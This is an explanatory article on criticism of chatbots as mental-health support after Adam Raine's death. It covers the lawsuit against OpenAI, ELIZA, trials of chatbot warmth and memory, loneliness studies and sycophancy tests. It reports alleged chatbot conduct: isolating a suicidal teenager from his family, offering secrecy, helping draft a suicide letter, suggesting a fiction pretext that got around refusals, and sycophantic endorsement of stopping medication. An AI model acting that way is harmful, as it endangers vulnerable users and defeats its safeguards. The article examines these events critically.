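# The criticism of AI chatbots as mental-health support after Adam Raine's death

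## Adam Raine's death and the article written about it

Adam Raine was a high-school student from Orange County, California, who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. For about seven months he had been using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, first for schoolwork and later to talk about his state of mind. On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Superior Court in San Francisco. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The suit was the first of its kind against the company, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), and others followed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* found a number of families pressing similar claims in San Francisco in December 2026. (In the United States,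 anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

Critics of chatbots as mental-health support now cite the case as an example. *The Therapeutic Illusion*, an article on the website of Captain Compliance, a firm that sells privacy-compliance software, opens with Raine's death. It argues that chatbots fail users clinically, expose what they confide and are inadequately covered by existing law. How well the case supports that argument depends on what happened, which the two sides only partly agree on.

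### What the parents allege

Adam Raine's parents set out their account in their *Complaint* of 26 August 2025 and revised it in their *First Amended Complaint*. Both are based on chat logs that the family found after his death.

According to Raine and Raine, their son began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, asking about geometry, chemistry, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. In October he used it to study the California driving rules, and he often asked about universities and how to become a doctor. In late autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious, and felt no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings; the parents object that it did not suggest a mental-health professional. In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad he found the possibility of suicide calming, and ChatGPT treated this as a common source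 of comfort. By March 2025, they allege, he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries facts about a user between conversations, had stored his age and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

His parents say they knew nothing of this. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Matthew Raine (2025) described his son as full of plans until his final weeks. The family thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. When they got into Adam's phone about a week after his death, they were looking for signs of bullying.

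The parents' gravest allegations concern January to April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed information about suicide methods, that he told it about four attempts between 22 March and 4 April, and that it continued the conversation each time. They also allege that it drew him away from people who might have stepped in. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him that he chose to show. After he had a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her for the time being. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it offered to help him write them a letter.

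The complaint also includes counts that Fortune (2025) and many other outlets repeated. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. OpenAI's moderation software gives each message a probability of containing self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to the parents, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with a probability above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April.

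These numbers need some care. A reply that gives the number of a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the figure of 1,275 cannot by itself show encouragement. Slightly more than half of the flagged messages (196 of 377) scored 50 percent or lower, and a system that reacted only to the most confident flags would have had 23 messages to react to. But 23 is a good many, and the parents' point survives the smaller number. They say the company had a running signal that a 16-year-old was in danger. As Nhando (2026) summarises the allegation in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, OpenAI's system never ended a session or alerted his parents. (Matthew Raine has since given looser figures from memory, 250 to 270 mentions by his son and 1,300 by ChatGPT, to Darrow, in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. The counts in the complaint are the better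 ones to use.)

The parents trace all this to decisions at OpenAI. They allege that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model their son used, the company dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm, and instead told it to stay in the conversation and give users who raised the subject room to feel heard. In February 2025, they say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care instead. Their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits the parents' theory, but he could also have been getting worse for other reasons and turned to the chatbot more often as a result.

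### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It mainly argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*. The company's lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Raine to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". They also wrote that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. They added that, in his last weeks, he said people in his life had ignored his repeated cries for help.

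The NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* covers the more contentious part of the filing, in which OpenAI argued that the boy's own "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. The company cited its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18, forbid use for suicide or self-harm, and forbid users to bypass the safeguards meant to prevent harmful replies or direct them to help. It also argued that other people had failed to respond to signs of distress, and said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health testing before release. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

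On the same day, OpenAI published a statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted portions of the chats that needed more context, and said it had given that context to the court.

### What is agreed, what is disputed and what is sealed

Though their accounts differ in tone, both sides accept that Raine confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT over months and that it repeatedly pointed him towards help. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT answered his most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to reach out. The Oman Observer reported that his father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the logs.

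They disagree about how many such messages there were and how much they mattered. Mukesh (2025), in *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, reports a Washington Post analysis of account data from the family's lawyers, which found 74 warnings, while OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals. The numbers may differ because OpenAI's wording also covers suggestions to talk to "trusted individuals". Neither number means much without knowing how often ChatGPT should have given a referral and did not. If 100 referrals had each followed a different flagged message, they would have covered about a quarter of the 377. The counts also don't show what happened after each referral, and the parents' main complaint is that the conversation simply continued.

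Both sides also agree that he wrote about earlier suicidal thoughts. The amended complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI treats this history as evidence that something other than ChatGPT caused his death. The history does make it harder to argue that a chatbot turned a healthy teenager suicidal, which is close to what his father told the Senate. It does much less to answer the allegation that ChatGPT made an existing danger worse, because people with such a history are the ones the safeguards are supposed to protect.

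Both sides say that Adam Raine got past ChatGPT's refusals by giving harmless-sounding reasons, such as that he was "building a character", but they disagree about who started it. His parents allege that he learned this from ChatGPT, which had said in an earlier reply, without being asked, that it could help if the question was for a piece of writing. OpenAI's word "misuse" is odd if he was accepting that offer, but fairer if he had already been using such pretexts for weeks. The order of the messages would show which came first.

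Adam's parents and OpenAI disagree most sharply about his family. His parents allege that ChatGPT repeatedly isolated him, while OpenAI says it kept directing him to people he trusted. Both accounts could be true of different moments, and one reply in the amended complaint partly supports each. In it, ChatGPT offered to help him think through who might be safest to talk to, and then offered to keep the matter between the two of them.

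The parents' side is not entirely consistent about the date of the offer to help with a letter. The amended complaint's opening summary puts it five days before the death, but the detailed narrative puts it in the early morning of 10 April, the day before. Edelson's statement places it in the last hours of Raine's life. The discrepancy is relatively minor, but it bears on Edelson's charge that OpenAI has no explanation for those last hours.

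The transcripts that could resolve much of this were filed with the court under seal. In an update of 17 December 2025, OpenAI said that the family wanted to keep only a selected portion sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. Ten days later the full conversations were still not public, according to a Washington Post report that Currier quotes on an ethics blog. The Post relied on an analysis by the family's lawyers, and PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, used portions that the family supplied. The quotations that most people have read were therefore selected by the family's side, and OpenAI's claim that they mislead rests on its own description of the rest.

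A complete record would show how often ChatGPT referred Raine to help, what it wrote in between, and who first brought up fiction. Whether ChatGPT caused his death depends on what he would have done without a chatbot, which the record could not show.

### What sort of program he was talking to

ChatGPT's replies come from a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text. The model computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In a chat, the model continues a text made up of OpenAI's standing instructions, as much of the conversation as the model can take in, and the user's latest message. Before release, OpenAI trains the model further to reply as a helpful assistant would, partly using people's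 judgments about which of several replies is better.

In this process, each reply depends heavily on what the user has already written, including any long run of messages about hopelessness. The process does not give the model a case file, a diagnosis or a professional duty.

The company then builds other software around the model, such as the memory feature and the moderation scorer. When the parents say in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems detected the crisis, they mean the scorer, and a high score does not by itself change what the model writes. They allege that the scorer was flagging messages while the model kept answering them, and that OpenAI had not connected the two in a way that would stop the conversation.

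Companies put this kind of model into products with quite different purposes:

- A general assistant is a chatbot for any task. ChatGPT is one. People may use it for emotional support, but its maker does not sell it for that.
- A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, a partner or a character. The best-known examples are on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities.
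- A purpose-built therapy chatbot is designed, usually with clinicians, to deliver a psychological treatment. Therabot, from researchers at Dartmouth College, is an example.

The Raine case differs from the earlier lawsuits because it concerns a general assistant, which Adam Raine, by his parents' account, started using for help with homework. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* contrasts ChatGPT with Character.AI, which its makers marketed as entertainment, and treats the Raine suit as a sign that the trouble extends across chatbot products generally. The Character.AI suits involve attachments to chatbot characters, which companion chatbots are designed to encourage. In Nhando's summary, Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, spent his last months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a character, and 13-year-old Juliana Peralta allegedly became dependent on one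 called Hero within three months of opening her account.

The categories of assistant, companion and therapy chatbot overlap, though. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gradually changed from an assistant to a companion without anyone choosing a different product. Character.AI has hosted companion chatbots that present themselves as therapists, so they look to users like purpose-built therapy chatbots.

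Captain Compliance mostly ignores these distinctions. It draws conclusions about "therapeutic chatbots" as a class from evidence about ChatGPT in the Raine case, therapist characters on Character.AI, and, in a passage about advertising, Meta's general assistant. The article says that such products avoid medical regulation because their makers present them as companions, which is true of Character.AI but not of ChatGPT. It barely mentions purpose-built therapy chatbots, the only kind designed as treatment, except as a hope for the future. A good clinical trial of a purpose-built product would not show that ChatGPT is safe for a suicidal teenager, nor does a death after months of talking to ChatGPT show that the purpose-built product is dangerous.

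### How many people use chatbots this way

Figures on chatbot use measure different things, and those given here all date from 2025. PolitiFact reported that an April analysis in Harvard Business Review found that people used generative AI for therapy and companionship more than for any other purpose. This ranking does not show what share of people use it that way. The television station WKBW cited a digital-safety study in which nearly one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction or relationships. That category includes emotional support, but it would also cover role-playing with a character for fun.

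The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's own data, covered in the news report *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. Such conversations are a small share of all ChatGPT use, but the service has so many users that even a small share involves a very large number of people. According to Matthew Raine's Senate testimony, Altman said in an interview that perhaps 1,500 people a week talk about suicide with ChatGPT and then kill themselves.

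That estimate is rough, and it doesn't measure whether the conversations helped, harmed or made no difference. With a million people a week raising the subject, some would die even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some who survive may do so partly because a reply referred them to a hotline. Lawsuits bring only the deaths to light, so they can show that a particular kind of failure occurs, if the allegations hold up, but not how often. The scale is also a problem for OpenAI, because at a million conversations a week, a safeguard that fails one time in a thousand would fail a thousand times a week.

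### The article and its argument

Captain Compliance sells software and services for privacy programmes, and the article ends by inviting the reader to book a demonstration. The page lists no author or date. It was online by 27 August 2026, but parts of the text are probably some months older. It describes advertising on ChatGPT as a plan, and it treats as recent a set of tests that two consumer groups, U.S. PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America, published in January 2026. The company has a commercial interest in more regulation, which is a reason to check the article's claims but not to assume they are false.

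The article's first sentence dates Adam Raine's death to October 2025, but he died in April. The October date is impossible because the article relies on the family's lawsuit and quotes a statement that OpenAI made in August, when the family filed the suit. The argument doesn't depend on the month, but the correct one appears in the early pages of the complaint.

A more serious weakness is that the article properly introduces the allegations as claims in the family's lawsuit but later treats them as established. It says the case demonstrates that advice to seek help is not enough, and by the end it lists "wrongful deaths" among documented harms. Wrongful death is a legal claim, and none of the suits against OpenAI had reached trial by late December 2025. The article also omits OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit, including the figure of more than 100 referrals, although that filing was already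 public when the consumer groups published their tests.

The argument itself is easier to assess once it is laid out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Chatbots agree too much. Companies train them on human ratings, raters like to be pleased, and so a chatbot confirms distorted thoughts that a therapist would question. The article cites the consumer groups' tests, in which chatbots first discouraged users from stopping an antidepressant and later supplied schedules for doing so.
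2. Their safeguards weaken in long conversations. Here the article quotes OpenAI's own admission of August 2025, which the Los Angeles Times (2025) also reported.
3. They hold users by attachment. Memory and personalisation keep people talking, and a user who gets better may leave. The article concedes that it has no evidence of companies deliberately aiming at this.
4. They cannot assess an illness or respond to a crisis. A chatbot cannot examine anyone, read medical records, ring a relative or check the next day that the person is safe.
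5. They are not confidential. In the tests, all five therapist characters on Character.AI promised confidentiality, while the company's terms allow it to train models on the chats and share data with third parties.
6. The law does not cover them. HIPAA, the US law that protects health information held by health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, does not reach chatbot companies, and neither American nor European rules set a clinical standard for what a chatbot may do.
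7. Governments should therefore regulate these systems as high-risk health interventions.

Some of the article's premises could be true even if others are false. The fifth would hold even for a chatbot that gave excellent advice. The sixth links the claim that chatbots cause harm to the conclusion that new law is needed. The Raine suit partly tests this premise, because the parents are relying on ordinary product liability and negligence law. If they win, the gap in existing law is narrower than the article implies. The case also bears on the first four premises, if the allegations are true.

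Some of the premises are also stronger than the evidence for them. A test in which a chatbot agreed too readily is evidence about one product at a certain date. But the article also claims that sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not) is a fundamental consequence of the training method. That claim covers every chatbot trained that way, and a few bad transcripts cannot establish it. The article moves between the two claims with little notice. Its strongest claim is about crisis response, where it calls the gap between a chatbot and a therapist unbridgeable. This is plausible for things that need a person in the room, but much less obvious for something like alerting an emergency contact, which ordinary software can do.

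The article also lacks a premise about what people would do without chatbots. Throughout, it compares chatbots with a competent therapist who takes notes, knows the limits of their expertise and follows up. Yet its opening paragraphs say that millions turn to chatbots because therapists are scarce and expensive. For someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, the chatbot should be compared with having no one to talk to. The chatbot may still be worse, and Raine's parents say it was in his case, because they believe it displaced a family who were there and would have helped. But that needs a separate argument, which the article does not make for most users.

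The fourth and fifth premises conflict in Adam Raine's case. The article faults chatbots for failing to keep confidences. His parents' complaint is nearly the reverse, that OpenAI's systems held evidence of what their son was planning and the company told no one. Therapists face the same conflict, and their rule is to keep a patient's confidence unless there is a serious and immediate danger to life, in which case they may break it. The article proposes notifying an emergency contact if the user consents. It is hard to be confident that Adam Raine would have consented, because he had written to ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his attempts.

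## Why a chatbot can seem like a therapist

Adam Raine presumably knew that ChatGPT was a program, since he had started out asking it about geometry. By his parents' account he still confided in it as people confide in a therapist. Captain Compliance calls the mistake behind this a therapeutic illusion, but the phrase appears only in the article's title, without a definition. One that fits the argument is the false impression that a chatbot is giving the care, judgment and confidentiality of a therapist. Someone under that impression may believe any of three things:

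- that the chatbot understands them, in the sense that something at the other end grasps their situation and minds how it turns out;
- that it is treating them, so that carrying on with the conversations should make an illness better;
- that it owes them something, such as keeping a secret or acting if they are in danger.

Any one of these can be true while the others are false. A self-help workbook can relieve depression without understanding its reader, and a good friend may understand someone well without providing any treatment. A competent human therapist does all three, which is probably why people who notice one of them in a chatbot assume the rest.

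### ELIZA

Chatbots seemed like therapists to people long before large language models existed. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's words. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence and rules for reassembling it, so a sentence beginning "I am" could come back as a question beginning "How long have you been", whatever the remaining words meant. If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

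Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who lets the client lead and mostly reflects back what the client says. He chose the role because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, and so continues to feel understood. Weizenbaum pointed out that any insight behind the request is "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He added that the feeling of being understood may be illusory with a human listener too.

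People took to ELIZA far more than Weizenbaum expected. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, some sat at the terminal for hours, and others refused to let him record what they typed. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists the reactions that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. These reactions match the beliefs about duty, treatment and understanding fairly closely.

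Times Higher Education's *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur* quotes Weizenbaum as later writing that a very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He came to think that computers should not give human-seeming responses. "Delusional" is too strong for much of what he saw, since a person can want privacy while typing about their marriage without believing that anyone is listening. The evidence is anecdotal, with no count of how many users the program fooled, but it does show that people can treat a program as a listener even when it does very little.

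ChatGPT does much more than ELIZA. It can answer at length about boats, and if a user mentions a quarrel with a brother, it may bring the brother up again later. ELIZA's users had to read understanding into its replies, whereas a modern chatbot's replies give people some reason to infer it. But fluent replies show only that the model handles language well, not that anyone has taken on a duty to the user.

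### Feeling an alliance with a machine

Psychotherapists value and measure the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. ELIZA's users felt something close to it. In the most common questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, patients rate statements about each of these parts, and developers of therapy chatbots now give it to their users. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy-chatbot company Woebot, cites an item from the inventory about whether users feel that the chatbot cares about them even when they do things it may not approve of.

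A user can sincerely give that item top marks, but this records only the user's impression. Researchers can also question a human therapist, whose care may or may not match that impression, but with a chatbot there is no second person to question. Self-reports about human relationships have the same weakness. Robert Levenson, a psychologist writing in the same collection, notes that some couples report being happy when everyone around them knows they are miserable.

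High alliance scores don't show that treatment works, either. Patients who report a strong alliance with a human therapist do tend to improve more, but patients who are already improving may think better of their therapist, and those therapists were delivering a treatment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, found that a chatbot can produce a feeling of alliance without treatment. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made warmer versions of the model by adding a numerical pattern to its internal calculations, and colder versions by subtracting it. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user.

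People who used a warm version of the model rated their sense of being understood about ten points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who used a cold one. After a month, the two groups did not differ measurably in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The study tested an ordinary model with the general public, so the bond may still matter in a purpose-built therapy chatbot. Darcy thinks it does, because users who feel respected are more willing to do demanding exercises. Testing her view would require measuring whether patients get better, not just how they rate the chatbot.

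The word "illusion" fits less well when a user knows that the chatbot is a machine and feels helped anyway. This person may have no false belief. They may use the chatbot as others use a diary, to put a worry into words, and be right that it calmed them down. If "illusion" covered this case, it would cover every comfort that does not come from a person, and the article's criticism that users are mistaken about something that can hurt them would lose its point.

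Knowing that a chatbot is a machine mainly protects users from the mistake of thinking it understands them. On average, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues continued to see the model as more of a tool than a friend, and most did not believe that AI is conscious. Yet 44 percent chose to say goodbye to it when the study ended, though this took up their own time. A user can know what a chatbot is and still assume that the chats are private, or that months of talking amount to getting help. According to the article, users in crisis have little reason to call a stranger at a hotline if they believe they are already getting help from the chatbot. An on-screen notice that the user is talking to an AI would not correct either assumption.

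Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has long studied how people relate to computers, objects to therapy-like conversations with chatbots even when users have no illusions about what they are talking to. In the Academy's collection, she calls these conversations "one-on-none" and argues that people who have them come to base their idea of empathy on what a machine can provide. Trials lasting a few weeks can hardly test such a slow change, though some researchers have begun to follow users for a year.

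### Memory and continued use

The first reason the article gives for why people keep talking to chatbots is memory. A therapist keeps notes to spot patterns, measure progress towards treatment goals and change course if something isn't working. The article argues that a chatbot's stored facts instead serve to keep the user talking, create the sense of an ongoing relationship and predict which replies will bring the user back.

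The contrast is fair for a general assistant, which has no treatment goals to record progress against. ChatGPT's memory allegedly held Raine's age and the words "primary lifeline", which would have alarmed a therapist who had them in their notes. But memory also has ordinary uses, such as sparing people from explaining their job again, and the one large experiment on whether it deepens attachment found little evidence that it does. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats. Those participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without, and saw it as slightly more of a friend. Otherwise memory mostly made no difference to attachment, and it made none to wellbeing. A warm manner mattered more, and people found the warm versions more personalised even without memory. A month of short chats may be too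 little for memory to have its effect.

The article moves from memory to money. It admits that it has no evidence of intent, but describes a "natural equilibrium" in which chatbots keep people "perpetually engaged", feeling understood without ever quite getting better.

Incentives can shape a product without anyone intending the result, so the admission does not refute the argument. But the argument holds only if the company earns more when people talk more, and people who recover talk less. Both are plausible for companion chatbots, where, as Darcy writes, the relationship is the product. They are less plausible for ChatGPT. When subscribers on a flat fee chat longer, OpenAI's computing costs rise but its revenue does not, though advertising would change that. And a teenager who stopped feeling desperate could still use ChatGPT for homework. Human therapists who charge by the session also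 earn more from patients who stay, but professional rules and licensing boards restrain them. The article would have made a stronger case if it had simply said that chatbot companies have no equivalent.

Kirk and colleagues describe a more specific mechanism. Companies typically train models on the preferences people express in single conversations, which is when a warm model is most appealing. In the first session of the trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the same month, participants grew sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness rose more steeply with the warm versions. For 23 percent of participants, across all versions, sadness grew while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming. They estimated that giving 23 people a warm model instead of a cold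 one would produce one extra case of this pattern. A company that trained on first impressions could therefore unintentionally produce a model that people find hard to leave.

The same researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. That fits the mechanism, though companies may also be giving people the friendlier manner they ask for. But chatbots are not always especially habit-forming. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

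### Loneliness and heavy use

According to studies of loneliness, lonely people turn to chatbots, and using chatbots probably makes people slightly lonelier. The evidence that heavy use in particular causes the harm is weaker than many critics suppose.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a randomised study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the model that Raine used. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, each combining a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a kind of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). The differences in loneliness were tiny. On a scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice ended about 0.03 or 0.04 lower than people who typed, after allowing for time spent. People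 who had to discuss personal topics ended 0.03 higher than people who chose their own, but they were also less dependent on the chatbot.

More worryingly, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and seeing less of other people. But participants chose how much time they spent with it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could still have made someone both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show how the same people would have done without one. It is also weak evidence about use like Raine's, because the average participant spent just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user under 28, while his parents allege that he spent hours a day on it.

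Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, provided the missing comparison by having people stop using AI. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty services in their browsers. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, by 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change.

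This is the best evidence so far that using AI causes some loneliness, but it has little to do with attachment. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they went without ChatGPT, some asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. The benefit of going without it was no greater for people who had been spending more time with AI each day, which doesn't fit well with the theory that heavy use is to blame. It was greater, though, for people who had had an account for longer. Such a small effect also calls for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group.

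Two year-long surveys bear on whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or follows from it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. People who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more went on to feel more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found lower wellbeing among those who stayed closely involved with their chatbots. They attribute most of this link to less time with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users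 answered the second survey, and it measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it cannot establish which changed first.

Talking to a chatbot may well relieve loneliness for an evening but leave it unchanged over two weeks. In short experiments, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, 2024) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. A longer trial at the University of British Columbia did not find the same benefit, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). For two weeks, 296 first-term students either texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a bot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's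 *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners did and eased bad moods, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

University students have plenty of other people to talk to, and Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks chatbots might do more for isolated people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she compares them to a snack worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who look to AI companions for emotional support. That finding is a correlation, and such people may have been worse off to begin with, so it is still unclear whether chatbots help isolated people.

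### Whether a chatbot should say "I"

Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told Darrow that AI is a good tool for research but that AI companionship is "a deception at its core", because the chatbot speaks in the first person and fakes empathy. He called this "a design choice". Turkle similarly argues that having a chatbot call itself "I" exploits people's readiness to respond to anything that seems like a person, and that a disclaimer cannot undo this when the rest of the experience contradicts it.

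Raine is right that companies have a choice. Kirk and colleagues raised and lowered one model's warmth with little loss of coherence. People found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones, and liked them more as the month went on. The trial can't show whether the word "I" matters by itself, because the warm versions also joked and claimed to have feelings. ELIZA's printed replies already used the word, as in "I am sorry to hear you are depressed".

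The trial gives only modest support to the usual defense of warmth, which is that it helps people disclose things, and that nobody can direct suicidal people to help if they never mention being suicidal. Warm versions raised people's comfort with disclosing by about 2.5 points out of 100, but the average across all versions was already 68, so people were opening up to the cold ones too. However, 16 percent of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the others. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the neutral voice failed to offer support more often than the expressive one. These drawbacks might lead a designer to settle on moderate warmth, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderate warmth produced the most attachment.

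Disclosure also has to lead to help. If ChatGPT's warmth made it easier for Adam Raine to confide in it, that warmth may also have given him less reason to tell anyone else.

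## Agreement where a therapist would challenge

A chatbot, like a good therapist, can be warm without agreeing with everything a user says. Agreement or flattery is sycophantic only when the model should have withheld it, so praising a good essay or confirming a correct answer is not sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between "social alignment" and "epistemic integrity", or roughly between getting on with people and being truthful with them.

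Therapists also distinguish agreement from empathy and validation. Empathy means understanding what someone feels and showing it. Validation means telling a patient that a feeling makes sense, given what has happened. A therapist can do both without agreeing with the patient's conclusions. Suppose a patient says their boss humiliated them and they will resign tonight. "That sounds awful" is empathetic, and "most people would be angry after that" validates the anger. "You're right, resign" endorses the plan. A sycophantic chatbot gives that last reply because the user seems to want it.

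Captain Compliance blurs this distinction by contrasting "agreeable and validating" replies with challenging ones. Therapists often do both within a few minutes, since a patient who feels understood is more likely to tolerate a difficult question. After Adam Raine's difficult talk with his mother, a validating reply could have acknowledged that it had hurt. The reply his parents quote went further and endorsed withdrawing from her.

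In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Boston University physician Clark (2025) calls it a misconception that psychotherapy is basically harmless affirmation. Patients give therapists emotional authority by turning to them for help, and Clark expects many users to give chatbots the same authority. If he is right, a chatbot's agreement could influence users more than a stranger's would.

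### Examining the evidence for a thought

Cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for depression and anxiety, includes cognitive restructuring. In this technique, the therapist and patient examine the evidence for a distressing thought, such as "Everyone hates me".

Suppose a patient says this after three friends don't answer a message about the weekend. The therapist first separates what happened from what the patient concluded, then asks what supports the conclusion (nobody replied) and what counts against it (one of the three rang last week, and another is working nights). Together they look for other explanations and settle on a thought that fits all the evidence, such as "my friends haven't answered and I feel left out". The patient might then test it by ringing one of the friends.

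A chatbot skips all of this when it replies that such friends don't deserve the user, and the reply can also make things worse. Someone who believes that everyone hates them may stop getting in touch, hear from fewer people as a result, and take the silence as confirmation.

Flat contradiction is not much better. "That's not true, lots of people love you" offers no evidence either, and the patient may decide that the therapist wasn't listening. Sometimes the thought is partly right. If classmates are bullying a teenager who says that everyone at school hates them, the teenager needs help with the bullying more than with the thought. This makes sycophancy hard to judge from a single reply. A reply that only validates might be a good opening, or the replies that follow might also do nothing but validate.

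### Two tests with invented patients

*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) reports the test by U.S. PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America on which the article relies. The test covered the four most used general therapist characters on Character.AI and the most used psychiatrist character. One researcher had a single continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each, playing an adult with anxiety and depression whose psychiatrist had recently switched them from the antidepressant Lexapro to another, Prozac. The invented patient slept badly, felt few strong emotions and thought the psychiatrist was getting it wrong.

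All five characters flattered the user or echoed the complaints at some point. Two of them, a therapist and the psychiatrist, first urged caution about stopping the drug, but later supported stopping and provided a plan for reducing the dose.

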